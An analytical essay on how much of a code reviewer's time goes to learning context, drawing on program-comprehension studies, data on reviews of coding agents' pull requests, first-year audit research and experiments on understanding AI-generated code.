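Repository size might matter little because programmers rarely try to understand a whole codebase. *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers* (Corritore and Wiedenbeck, 2000) describes two strategies that Littman and colleagues identified in the 1980s. Programmers who read systematically try to understand the program broadly before changing it, while those who read as needed study only the parts that seem to matter for the task. If reviewers read as needed, a thousand unrelated files in the shop's repository should add almost no work.

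Experienced developers describe their own work in much this way. Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 of them and found what they call a "desire not to comprehend". The developers preferred to treat a component as a black box, knowing what it does but not how, and looked inside only when they had to, for example to repair it. One said that when 50 other people keep changing a system, you have to "learn on demand".

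Levy and Feitelson conclude that understanding every part of a system becomes impractical once it exceeds a certain size or has more than a few developers. Even a maintainer of a very large repository is therefore unfamiliar with much of it. When she reviews a change in a part she has never worked on, knowing other parts may spare her the initial work of getting oriented in the codebase, but she still has to understand the code involved in the change.

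They also mention Kulkarni, who tried to understand a 500,000-line system in order to reuse it and found that about 25,000 lines, or 5%, were critical. Reviewing one change should usually require reading much less. Still, 25,000 lines is more than anyone can study in an afternoon, so reading selectively doesn't always make the task small.

Corritore and Wiedenbeck measured selective reading in an experiment with 30 professional programmers, who worked on an airline database program of about 800 lines. They studied the program for half an hour, made a practice change, and returned seven to ten days later to make two more. The table shows the average share of files they opened at each stage.

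| Type of file | Initial study | First later change | Second later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 75% | 38% | 15% |
| Declarations of data and functions | 76% | 43% | 45% |
| Working code | 75% | 57% | 55% |
| All files | 75% | 46% | 39% |

The programmers almost stopped using the documentation once they knew the program, but they still opened more than half of the working code for each change. They seem to have done some of the work of acquiring context only once, at the start, and repeated the rest with every task. The figures cover only which files they opened, not how long they spent on them or what they learned.

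An 800-line program is also a poor model of the shop's repository. Someone can open 39% of such a program in a few minutes, but 39% of a 500,000-line system is 195,000 lines. The share that people read must fall as programs grow, and this experiment can't show how quickly. Other early research doesn't help much. In their 1995 survey, *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, von Mayrhauser and Vans found only one experiment on these questions that used more than 40,000 lines of code. They also noted that most theories assumed a programmer wants to understand all of the code, although a partial understanding may be more efficient for a specialised task.

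Reading as needed puts reviewers at a particular disadvantage. According to Corritore and Wiedenbeck, Littman and colleagues found that systematic readers changed programs more successfully, and suggested that these readers were better at noticing how one part of a program affected another. A reviewer usually sees the change after the tests have passed, so she has to guess which unread files matter.

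Some connections are also hard to find by reading code. The shop's nightly program might read the same database table as the refund code without calling that code, so a search for callers would miss it.

A larger repository may therefore reduce a review's accuracy more than it lengthens the review. A reviewer can skim all of a 40-file repository and will probably come across the nightly program. She can't skim 20,000 files, and if she reads only the ones that seem relevant, she spends about as long as before but misses the problem.

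### What reviewers mention from outside the change

If reviewers need more of the surrounding project in larger repositories, their comments might refer to it more often. Farrag tested this with a program that picks out names in review comments, such as file paths and functions, and looks them up in the repository as it stood before the change. A comment counts as referring to the surrounding project if at least one name belongs to something outside the files the pull request changed. One reviewer's whole comment in the open-source project cybersemics/em was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched.

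Farrag's main sample consists of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026 in 2,034 public repositories. Of these comments, 6.5% named existing code or files outside the change. When the program looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched by chance.

The odds of such a reference were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a share of 6.5% means odds of 0.065/0.935, or about 0.070. Multiplying by 1.35 gives odds of 0.094, or a share of 8.6%. The table shows the average share, followed by the shares after applying the ratio once and twice.

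| Repository size | Share of comments naming outside code | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6.5% | – |
| 10 times as many code files | 8.6% | 7.4% to 10.0% |
| 100 times as many code files | 11.2% | 8.4% to 14.9% |

The share of review comments that name outside code less than doubles when the repository becomes a hundred times larger. The share is also small, with Farrag's model predicting 3.1% for fairly small repositories and 6.7% for fairly large ones. Since a reviewed pull request by an agent draws between three and four such comments on average, reviewers name outside code in roughly one in eight reviewed pull requests in small repositories and one in four or five in large ones.

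Even that modest rise may stop once repositories reach a certain size. In repositories with fewer than 1,500 code files, the odds were 1.67 times as high for each tenfold increase, but in larger ones the ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.41. Farrag chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but a separate test without a dividing line also showed the rise slowing as repositories grow. The estimate for large repositories is too imprecise to rule out a continued rise or a fall.

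A flattening would make sense if reviewers can know most of a small repository but only part of a large one. Going from 100 files to 1,000 gives them more code to mention, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 mostly adds code they have never seen. Farrag considers this explanation but can't distinguish it from others, such as that the program may miss more references in large repositories, where many files and functions share a name.

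Comments refer to outside code more often in larger repositories, whether an agent or a person wrote the change. In the 1,845 repositories with comments on both kinds of pull request, the odds of such a reference rose by a factor of 1.40 per tenfold increase in repository size for agents' pull requests and 1.41 for people's. Some of Farrag's other comparisons showed a slightly steeper rise for agents, but it disappeared when the model accounted for which agent wrote the code and in which month. Larger repositories may simply contain more existing code worth mentioning.

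An increase of about a third in references doesn't imply that the time spent acquiring context also rose by a third. A maintainer may remember the name of a function in two seconds, while an outsider finds it after half an hour of searching, and both leave the same comment. A reviewer who spends an hour learning about the nightly program and concludes that the change is safe may leave no comment at all. If the agent had already found the right function, the reviewer would have no reason to mention it, even though she needed the same knowledge to check the work.

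Farrag also found no sign that reviewers who belong to a project name outside code more often. On agents' pull requests, the odds for reviewers whom GitHub listed as owners, members or collaborators were 0.89 times those for other reviewers, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.17. On people's pull requests, the ratio was 1.00. This counts against treating the references as a sign of familiarity, since maintainers ought to know more of the existing code. But GitHub's labels are rough, and many of the other reviewers may be regular contributors. Other reviewers may also find such code by searching, or maintainers may know about it and not mention it.

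Measurement errors add further doubt. Checks on a sample of comments suggest that about 80% of the references the program found were correct, but it found only 59% of the real references on agents' pull requests. When Farrag used the sample to correct a simpler version of the model, the ratio fell from 1.56 to 1.22. The corrected interval, 0.88 to 1.69, is wide because the sample had only 300 labelled comments, and it includes 1, which would mean repository size has no effect. Larger repositories probably get somewhat more of these references, but the study is weak evidence that repository size makes reviews take longer.

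### Large changes and slow repositories

More studies look at the size of changes, but they also rarely measure review time. Farrag summarises several of them. *The Dose Makes the Agent* (Destefanis et al., 2026) related the size of agents' changes to their chance of being merged and to friction during review, and found a negative relation for every agent. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani et al., 2026) also found that projects merged larger agent changes less often.

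These results fit the idea that changes touching many files are harder to review, but they have other explanations. An agent has more chances to make a mistake in a change to 30 files than in a change to three, so even a reviewer who understood everything would reject the larger change more often. Larger changes may also come from harder tasks. Among the rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues examined, the most common reasons included failed tests and duplication of other work, and a reviewer can reject a pull request for either reason without having struggled with context.

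The number of files is more relevant than the number of lines. Beller and colleagues (2014) studied human reviews in two open-source projects and found that, in one of them, tasks that altered more files and more code led to more changes during review. Perhaps more worryingly, Bosu and colleagues found that the proportion of useful comments falls as a change includes more files. Reviewers of large changes may therefore find more to correct in total, while a smaller share of their comments is useful.

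None of these measures captures a footprint, because they count only the code the author edited, not the code that depends on it. The one-line edit to the shop's rounding function would count as one of the smallest changes possible. If footprint is what matters, a study that measures edited lines or files instead will probably underestimate the footprint's effect, because it groups dangerous small changes with harmless ones.

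Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed in 392 repositories. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation, even after Russo adjusted for the size of the change, the agent that wrote it and several features of the repository.

Adjusting for codebase size and age together removed less than 1% of the difference in review speed between repositories. If large codebases were the main reason for slow reviews, it should have removed much of that difference. Russo had already adjusted for popularity, programming language and activity, and larger repositories tend to be more popular, so those earlier adjustments may have absorbed part of the effect of size. But large differences remain that codebase size doesn't explain.

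Some of those differences could come from the effort needed to learn a project before reviewing any change to it. Two repositories may each have 5,000 files, but one may be much easier to learn if it has clear tests and the other relies on what a retired programmer remembers. This effort would then be fixed within a project but would vary between projects for reasons unrelated to size.

Russo's data can't test this because they record waiting time, not minutes of work. In the wider dataset Russo drew from, 58% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The share of pull requests that drew any review or comment also varied enormously between repositories. A repository's pull requests may be merged quickly because its code is easy to understand, or because its owner merges whatever the agent produces.

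Russo also compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same 280 repositories. In a repository one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) slower than average, the typical wait was about 2.8 times as long for agents' pull requests and 2.2 times as long for people's. Accounting for the number of files and top-level folders each pull request touched barely changed the contrast between the two groups. Agents' and people's pull requests both changed a median of three files, so the number of files could hardly explain a difference between them, but footprint could still affect how long each review takes.

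The evidence best fits a fixed initial effort plus further effort that grows with the change's footprint. Programmers read selectively, and repository size has at most a modest association with the comments they write and almost none with how long pull requests wait. The role of footprint is inferred mainly from what a reviewer has to know. The findings on change size are consistent with it, but no study here timed reviewers on changes with small and large footprints. Repository size probably still matters indirectly, because a larger repository makes the footprint harder to find.

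### When an agent's task gets longer

Agents make somewhat larger changes than people by some measures. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that, among developers who had adopted coding agents, commits (individual saved changes) made with an agent's help tended to add more lines in more files than those written by people alone. The difference in files was small and appeared only among the larger commits. A quarter of commits changed at least four files with an agent, compared with at least three without. In Farrag's comparison of reviewed pull requests, agents' changes were no larger than people's, with a median of five files for agents and six for people.

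These figures don't show what happens when agents work for days on one task. A longer task could stay within the same few files, in which case the footprint would hardly grow. If an agent spends three days adding and testing partial refunds, the reviewer has to learn only about refunds. She has three areas to learn if the agent also adds loyalty points and a new way of tracking stock in that time.

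The reviewer also has to consider how the areas affect one another. Three areas form three pairs, while ten form 45. Most pairs won't interact in a well-organised codebase, but a reviewer needs some context to know which ones do. She might not realise, for example, that refunds affect loyalty points when a customer returns something bought with points. The context needed to review a change that crosses many areas could therefore grow faster than the number of edited files.

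How this affects the strong claim, that outsiders spend more than half of their review time on context, depends on how long they take to learn about each file compared with checking it. Suppose an outsider needs 80 minutes to get oriented, which was the average gap for METR's contractors, and six minutes to check each file in the footprint. The table shows the share of her time that goes to context if she also needs zero, four or eight minutes to learn about each file.

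| Files in the footprint | No learning per file | 4 minutes per file | 8 minutes per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 67% | 73% |
| 30 | 31% | 53% | 64% |
| 100 | 12% | 44% | 59% |

If reviewers acquire context only at the start, it takes up a small share of a large review. If they also spend four minutes learning about each file, context takes more than half of the review time until the footprint reaches 40 files, and less than half after that. At eight minutes per file, it always takes more than half, because learning about a file takes longer than checking it. The strong claim can therefore hold for very long agent tasks only if reviewers keep learning throughout the review.

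METR's results give a slight reason to expect each additional file to add little time. The contractor who added comments to ten files fell behind a maintainer by only 12 minutes more than the contractor who fixed a missing-file error did. But comments can't break other code, so that task affected almost nothing outside the ten files. Learning what depends on ten files of refund logic would probably take much longer.

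The hours spent on context grow even when their share of the review time falls. At four minutes per file, a footprint of 100 files requires eight hours for context and ten for examination. Few companies will give an outsider more than two working days to review one pull request, so she will probably read a small part of the footprint and rely on the tests for the rest. If the agent submitted refunds, loyalty points and stock tracking separately, each review would be easier, but somebody would still have to check how they work together.

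## What do first-year audits show about learning a new client?

Financial auditors are accountants from independent firms who check whether a company's accounts are right in all important respects. They often spend weeks on a single client, while few companies would let an outsider spend that long reviewing one pull request. Like someone reviewing an agent's work, auditors examine a large body of work that they didn't produce. They also return to the same clients every year, and their firms record their hours. When a company changes auditors, researchers can compare the new firm's first audit of that client with audits by firms that already know their clients. In the clearest measurement, first-year audits took about 17% more hours than normal, a far smaller gap than METR found between its contractors and its maintainers.

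### What a new auditor has to learn and repeat

Suppose the online shop hires a new accounting firm. The auditors have to learn how the shop earns its money, which systems produce its figures and who can change them. For example, they would need to know about the nightly refund program. They also have to understand the shop's controls, the procedures that prevent or catch mistakes, such as a check that nobody refunds the same payment twice. The US General Accounting Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, surveyed accounting firms for its report *Public Accounting Firms* (2003). About 95% of the larger firms thought this kind of knowledge was of great or very great importance for detecting problems in a client's accounts.

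New auditors must also check the opening balances, the amounts a company carries over from the previous year. If the shop overstated its stock by $50,000 last December, this year's profit will be $50,000 too low, even if every entry since then is correct. A returning auditor already checked those balances a year ago. Some new auditors also re-audit whole past years. Lennox notes in a paper on this practice that it lets them discover errors the previous firm missed.

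Other work is done twice because the company changes auditors partway through the year. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, give the example of a firm that tests a company's controls from January to June and loses the client in the autumn. The new firm then has to assess the controls for the same six months.

New auditors can save some effort by reading the previous firm's papers, which record what it tested and what it concluded. The larger firms in GAO's survey generally saw more value in better access to the previous team and its papers than in extra tests of their own.

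A new auditor acquires context by learning the business and reading the papers. Because they are new, the auditor also has to check opening balances and repeat tests, but this is mostly repeated examination. The extra hours in a first-year engagement therefore probably overstate the extra time spent acquiring context.

### Recorded hours

Two early studies of a single firm's clients found no sign that audit hours fell as the firm gained experience with a client. Gist (2008), in *An Analysis Of Firm Level Auditor Tenure On Audit Hours*, suspected that the saving might depend on the client's size, in which case an average over all clients could hide it. The paper used 75 audits of public companies from around 1991, carried out by four international accounting firms. The average audit took 836 hours, of which partners, the most senior staff, worked 37.

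Gist's model adjusts for the number of subsidiaries and sites, the client's financial risks and other features of the company. In the model, the ratio of audit hours in the first year to yearly hours once the auditor has had the client for more than three years is e^1.398 × A^(−0.144), where A is the client's assets in thousands of dollars. The table shows what this formula implies.

| Client's assets | First-year hours compared with an established auditor's |
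|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% more |
| $5 million | 19% more |
| $16 million | about the same |
| $68 million (the median client) | 18% fewer |
| $1 billion | 45% fewer |

The lower half of the table is odd, since learning about a billion-dollar company can't take negative time. Gist suggests that auditors who know a large client may more readily recognise that it needs more work. If so, new auditors of large clients save time because they don't see all the work that is needed, like the outsider who approves the partial refunds after forty minutes.

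That finding would be important if it were solid, but only about nine of the 75 audits were first-year engagements. The model's two first-year terms were both statistically significant for the hours of senior staff, the grade below manager, but neither was significant for total hours. Adding the auditor's years with the client also barely improved the model's predictions. Gist concludes that any learning was too small to matter economically.

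An older thesis, Wright's *Time Reduction Curves as Applied to Certified Public Accounting Firms* (1972), followed the same clients from year to year, which is a better way to look for learning. It used two or three consecutive years of hours for 102 audits by 14 firms. Hours fell by an average of 2.7% in the second year and by about another 4.6% in the third. At those rates, a 500-hour audit would take 464 hours two years later. However, Wright's "year one" was the first year of data, and many of the firms may already have known the client by then, so the steepest part of the learning could have happened before the study began.

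Wright also found that hours fell most when the audit changed little and the same people returned. National firms staffed their audits with newcomers about twice as heavily as local firms did. This points to a weakness in nearly all of this research, which measures how long the accounting firm has known the client, even though a firm in its tenth year may send a team that has never audited the company. Gist wanted to study individual auditors instead, but contacts at the firms said that few would supply the data.

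Later studies with more data found a clear first-year increase. Italy has required companies to change auditors periodically since 1975, which helps researchers because many changes happen on schedule rather than after a dispute. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new auditors there worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year. For the median audit in Gist's sample, which took 556 hours, a 17% increase would be about 95 extra hours.

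The largest set of recorded hours comes from the US audit regulator. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses these records to study 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014, including 431 changes of audit firm. Audit hours were much higher in the first year after a change of firm, then fell over the next four years. Partners' hours did not measurably change, so the extra work seems to have fallen on less senior staff. The increase was much smaller when only the partners changed.

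Gipper and colleagues compared each client with itself over time, which probably explains why they found an effect and Gist did not. The audits in Gist's sample took from 33 to 3,110 hours. With differences that large between clients, a 17% increase in nine of them would be very hard to detect.

Elshafie found no difference in effort between first-year and later audits in the United States. This is weaker evidence than the recorded hours, because Elshafie estimated effort indirectly from commercial databases of companies' published information.

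Accounting firms' own estimates are higher than the Italian figure. GAO received answers from 74 of the 97 firms with at least ten public clients, and 96% of those that answered said a first-year audit costs more than a repeat audit. From the most common answers, GAO estimated that it costs 21% to 39% more. Nearly all the firms opposed a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly, so they had a reason to give high estimates.

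GAO also asked large companies how much a new auditor would cost them in employee time. The most common answers implied that helping the auditor understand the company's operations and systems would cost 11% to 39% of the first-year fee. Software reviews must also take time from people who already know the code. When an outside reviewer asks a maintainer why the refund code waits for the bank, both spend time on the question, but a log of the reviewer's hours would omit the maintainer's time.

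### What the extra hours imply about context

The strong claim is that outsiders spend more than half of their review time on context. An increase of 17% to 39% is too small to support that claim unless auditors also spend a lot of time on context in ordinary years. They spend some, because every audit requires learning what has changed. The table shows the share of a first-year audit that context would take up if GAO's cost estimates are treated as hours and all of the extra time goes to context.

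| Extra first-year hours | Repeat audits need no context time | Repeat audits are 20% context | Repeat audits are 40% context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (Italy) | 15% | 32% | 49% |
| 21% (low US estimate) | 17% | 34% | 50% |
| 39% (high US estimate) | 28% | 42% | 57% |

The strong claim holds only if established auditors spend at least 30% of their hours on context, even with the highest estimate, and over 41% with the Italian one. Those shares are possible, but none of these studies measured them. These figures also assume that all the extra time goes to context, which favours the claim, because some of that time goes to opening balances and repeated tests.

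A large audit is closer to reviewing a week-long agent run than to making a five-minute fix. METR's contractors spent about 80 minutes acquiring context on small tasks, which was most of their time. A new auditor might spend 95 hours on it, but in a job that takes hundreds. Both results fit the idea that context takes up a smaller share of a longer job, though learning a whole company takes far more hours.

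### Why fees are a poor guide

Most researchers can't get auditors' recorded hours, so they study audit fees, which public companies must disclose. Judged by fees alone, first-year audits look unusually easy. Barua and colleagues reviewed 34 US studies published from 2011 to 2018, and 27 of them reported significantly lower fees in the year a company changed auditors.

The economist Linda DeAngelo explained in 1981 why an audit firm might charge less for a first-year audit even though it costs the firm more. As Barua and colleagues describe her model, changing auditors is costly for a client, so the current auditor can charge somewhat more than its costs without losing the business. Competing firms expect this future profit, so they offer first-year fees low enough to offset it in order to win the client.

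Suppose a first-year audit of the shop costs a firm $120,000 and each later audit costs $100,000, for which the firm can charge $110,000. Four later audits would earn it a profit of $40,000, so firms competing for the client would cut the first-year fee to $80,000, which is $40,000 below cost. That fee is 20% less than a later audit costs the firm, even though the first audit costs 20% more than a later one.

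The Italian data are similar. New auditors charged 16% less than normal while working 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Their later fees more than made up for the discount.

In the United States, however, much of the apparent discount may come from how companies report fees. A company that changes auditors in October has usually paid the old firm to review its first two quarters, but it has to disclose only what it paid the new one. Researchers then compare part of a year's fees with a full year's. Barua and colleagues examined 46,970 annual reports, including 3,102 from years with a change of auditor, and found that only 38% of the companies that changed had disclosed both fees. At the companies that did, the two fees together were 6.5% higher than a normal year's.

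They also estimated that the new auditors would have charged about 15% more than normal for a full year. That is close to the increase in Italian hours, but the estimate is shaky because it depends on projecting fees back to an appointment on the first day of the year, and only 17% of the changes happened in the first quarter.

Even an accurate fee doesn't show how much work went into learning the client. In GAO's survey, 85% of the larger firms said they were more likely to absorb the extra first-year cost than to pass it on. Lennox found that new auditors didn't earn higher fees for re-auditing past years, although the work delayed their reports. Likewise, if the shop paid a flat rate for each pull request, a contractor who hoped for more work might spend two unpaid hours learning about refunds and still send the same invoice as a maintainer.

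### Time to learn and the quality of the audit

The most useful evidence about accuracy comes from research on when companies hire a new auditor. In *Does the Timing of Auditor Changes Affect Audit Quality?* (2020), Cassell, Hansen, Myers and Seidel compared companies that changed auditors at different points in the financial year with companies that didn't change. They looked for misstatements, which are significant errors in accounts that an auditor has already approved.

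Companies that hired a new auditor before the end of the third quarter had no more misstatements than companies that kept their old one. Those that hired during the fourth quarter or later were more likely to have misstatements. The difference was greater at companies with more lines of business, where an auditor has more to learn.

If the shop's financial year ends in December, auditors who start in March have nine months to learn how refunds work before the year closes. Auditors who start in late November are also new to the shop but have only about five weeks before their profession's busiest season begins. In a conference version of the study, Seidel, Myers and colleagues report that the late starters' disadvantage didn't persist into their second year. They conclude that the learning curve lasts only one or two quarters on average.

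New auditors who lack context may still reach normal accuracy by working longer if they have enough time, and make more mistakes if they don't. However, *The Timing of Auditor Hiring* (2017) links late auditor changes with both lower quality and longer delays before the audit report, so some auditors who start late seem to take extra time and still produce lower-quality audits.

The main rival explanation is that companies that change auditors late are already in trouble. Most companies settle on their auditor early in the year, so a later firing means that something changed. In Mendoza College of Business' *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, the researcher Burks suspects disputes over possible misstatements. Companies that fired their auditor in the third quarter or later were roughly 40% more likely to have to correct their accounts.

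Disputes could explain why the problem fades by the second year, since they may be over by then. They could also explain the stronger effect at complex companies, where there is more to dispute. The result for third-quarter changes is harder to explain this way. Firings in that quarter predicted corrections, but companies that had a new auditor in place by the end of it had no more misstatements than usual. The two studies use different dates and measures, so this only modestly favours learning time as the explanation. A stronger test would use companies that were legally required to change auditors and whose new auditors started at different points in the year for unrelated reasons.

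Other research on first-year quality is mixed. Gipper and colleagues found that the regulator's inspectors were more likely to report a deficiency in a new auditor's first year, and think unfamiliarity with the client is a likely reason. Their finding is strong evidence because inspectors examine the audit itself. In Italy, the quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. This fits GAO's survey, in which more than 83% of the firms and companies with an opinion also said an auditor needs at least two to three years to become sufficiently familiar with a client.

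Partadinata, Carson and colleagues, in *Audit Quality in Initial Audit Engagements*, found no average difference in quality between 443 first-year audits and later ones. Quality was higher in the first year at companies whose accounts looked least reliable, particularly when the previous auditor had resigned. The researchers measured quality by whether the gap between a company's profit and its cash flow was unusual for its industry. This measure is rough because a company can have unusual figures for honest reasons. A new auditor may also be stricter after a resignation because the client is plainly risky, which would offset some of the harm from knowing less about it.

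*Effects of new clients on the audit quality*, a thesis using US data from 2017 to 2021, found that the quality of partners' existing audits fell when they took on a new client. The decline came from clients that had changed audit firms, not from cases where a new partner joined a team that already knew the client. If reviewers are similar, a maintainer who has to learn another team's project may check agents' changes to her own project less carefully. Measuring only her hours and mistakes on the new project would miss this effect.

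### How far the comparison carries

Companies in the same country follow broadly similar accounting rules, so an auditor's general skill replaces some familiarity with the client. An auditor who has counted one retailer's stock knows roughly how to count another's. In South Korea, the accountants' institute even publishes standard hours for audits, with an adjustment for whether the audit is a first one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement*. A similar schedule for code review would be hard to write, because software projects follow few common rules and many of their conventions are unwritten. An outsider may therefore need relatively more time to learn a codebase than to learn a set of accounts.

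Auditing standards also require auditors to understand a client before they sign, and a firm that signs carelessly can face a lawsuit or regulatory action. A code reviewer can usually approve a pull request without showing that she understood the project. The extra hours in first-year audits are therefore closer to the time reviewers need when they actually learn the context. Under weaker rules, reviewers would probably spend less time learning it and make more mistakes.

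In another respect, auditors have the harder job, because they give an opinion on the whole company, while a reviewer needs to know only the parts of the project that the change could affect. A reviewer also doesn't have to recheck last year's code before approving today's change, so an ordinary review has no close equivalent to an auditor's work on opening balances.

The greatest difference between audits and agent work is how long the reviewer's knowledge stays useful. An audit covers a year, and much of what an auditor learns about a client in March will still be true in December, but agents can change a project every day. Suppose an outsider needs 80 minutes to learn about the shop's refunds and two hours to examine each pull request. If her knowledge lasts for ten pull requests, learning takes up 6% of her time. If agents rewrite the refund code after every two pull requests and she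 has to start again, learning takes up 25%. At that pace, the shop's maintainers would also have to keep relearning the code.

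## Do people lose familiarity with code that agents write?

Maintainers usually keep up with a changing project because they write many of the changes themselves. If agents write the changes, maintainers may gradually lose familiarity with the code they review. Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls this erosion of a team's shared understanding "cognitive debt". In the most direct experiment, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found that people understood code they had generated with AI somewhat less well than code they had written, but much better than code they had never seen. The experiment tested individuals on short programs soon after they had produced them. The evidence that whole teams lose familiarity with their software over months comes from practitioners' reports.

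The answer affects every comparison between maintainers and outsiders. METR's maintainers finished small issues about 80 minutes sooner than its contractors, largely because they already knew the repository. If agents had written that repository, the maintainers might have known it less well, and the gap would have been smaller only because they worked more slowly.

### What programmers learn by writing code

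The idea behind cognitive debt goes back to "Programming as Theory Building", a 1985 essay by the computer scientist Peter Naur. As Storey explains it, Naur argued that a program is both its source code and a theory in the developers' minds of what the program does, how the code carries out their intentions and how they could change it. The online shop's code shows that the software waits for the bank before it retries a refund, but the developers' theory also includes knowing that double payments led to the wait and that removing it would bring them back. Usually no single person holds the whole theory, and Storey doesn't think anyone needs to, as long as the team together knows enough to change the system safely.

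Storey argues that writing code, even messy code, forces people to build at least a partial mental model of it. A programmer who adds partial refunds by hand has to decide what happens to the sales tax. She may check what else uses the payments table and discover the nightly program. If an agent makes the change, it can settle the same questions without her learning that they came up. Cognitive debt can build up this way even when the agent's code is well designed and well tested, so it differs from technical debt, which is the extra work that shortcuts in the code create later.

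Storey saw an extreme case in an entrepreneurship course she taught. By week seven or eight, one student team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together.

The story illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence. The diagnosis is Storey's own, and the students had also been rushing and hadn't written down their reasons. In her first account, a blog post, she doesn't mention whether AI wrote the team's code, but in a later article she presents the team as an example of how generative AI speeds up development. Storey accepts that teams had this problem before AI, but she thinks the gap now grows faster and is harder to notice.

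Critics such as Michael Würsch reply that a team with clear specifications, rigorous reviews and thorough tests wouldn't lose this knowledge. Storey agrees in principle, but thinks making code easier to produce changes the incentives, since even a disciplined team can now add to a system faster than its members can understand what was added. Both sides expect a team that reads agents' changes carefully to keep more of its knowledge, so they differ mainly over how many teams will do that under pressure to deliver.

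### Forgetting without AI

Maintainers also forget code they wrote themselves, so their familiarity with agent-written code should be compared with their imperfect memory of their own. In 2018, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues surveyed developers about their familiarity with files in their projects. According to *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022), they concluded that Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, in which people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, also applies to software. They also found a fairly strong relation between familiarity and repetition. The developers rated their own familiarity, so the results may partly reflect confidence rather than knowledge.

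Delegating work to an agent could remove the repetition that keeps people familiar with code. Suppose the refund code changes once a month, and the shop's maintainer loses half of her familiarity with it every three months. Writing a change herself restores all of her familiarity, while carefully reviewing an agent's change restores half of what she has lost. These rates are invented to illustrate what affects her familiarity.

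| What happens each month | Familiarity after the change | Familiarity before the next change |
|---|---|---|
| She writes the change | 100% | 79% |
| An agent writes it and she reviews it carefully | 83% | 66% |
| An agent writes it and she approves it unread | keeps falling | 6% after a year |

At these rates, she loses far more by not reading than by not writing. But if a careful monthly review restored only a tenth of what she had lost, her familiarity would stay between 28% and 35%. So the result depends heavily on how much people learn from prompting and checking compared with writing. The last row also overstates what she knows, because the agent keeps changing the code and some of what she remembers will no longer be true.

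### Finding errors in generated code

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 people, including students, academic staff and professional developers, in a crossover design. Each person wrote one short Java program without AI, produced another with help from an AI chat, and only read the task description for a third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and initially hid the purpose of the study so that participants wouldn't read the code unusually closely.

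The researchers then planted errors in the programs, for example by reversing a condition or shifting a number by one, and asked participants to find them. They planted four errors in each program that a participant had produced and five in the third program, a ready-made solution that the participant had never seen.

| | Own code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
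| Average time on the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error, from a statistical model | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People found errors 20% faster in code they had written than in code they had generated, and they found 11% more of them. The difference in time per error was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), but the difference between generated and unseen code was much clearer.

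The unseen code provides a baseline for estimating how much familiarity people lost by generating code instead of writing it. Compared with reading a program for the first time, having written it saved people 54.7 seconds per error, and having generated it saved 45.6 seconds, or 83% as much. Measured by errors found, generating the code gave people 61% of the advantage of writing it. People evidently learned a lot about the code by prompting a chat, judging its answers and getting the result to work.

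That is reassuring for someone who supervises an AI closely, but less so for a colleague who reviews the pull request afterwards. She didn't write the prompts or see the failed attempts. Even if she knows the rest of the project well, she is more like someone reading unseen code when she reads the changed lines.

With AI, participants finished programming in about 14 and a half minutes instead of nearly 25, and spent only half a minute longer looking for errors. But they missed 20% of the errors instead of 11.5%. Ten of the 33 people whose interviews the researchers analysed said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Screen recordings showed no clear increase in testing when people used AI, despite the time they saved.

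Many participants didn't notice a difference in their understanding either. Before searching for errors, they rated how well they understood each program. Of the 33 participants, 18 gave their own code and their generated code the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher, and 3 rated the generated code higher. The ratings predicted how quickly people found errors, but a maintainer who relied on her own sense of familiarity could still miss a moderate loss.

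### How far the experiment carries

The test partly measured memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. A reviewer checking an agent's new change has no original to remember. The planted errors were also visible in the program itself, so participants could find them without the kind of knowledge Naur and Storey have in mind, such as knowing about something like the shop's tax rule or its nightly program.

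Each task required only one method, a named block of code that does one job. One method, for instance, removed a line break from the end of a piece of text. Three participants thought the difference was negligible at this size but expected it to grow with larger tasks. Participants also had little time to forget the code. After six months, the author's advantage might have faded until all three kinds of code were equally unfamiliar, or it might have lasted longer than the knowledge of people who had used AI.

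The AI was Qwen3-32B, a small chat model, with its reasoning mode switched off. It failed the grade-calculation task on the first attempt in all ten trials run before the study. Participants therefore had to find and correct its mistakes, and some said that making mistakes while programming had later helped them guess where to look. People who use a 2026 agent have fewer mistakes to correct and may learn less as a result. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model could also have the opposite effect if its code is closer to what developers expect.

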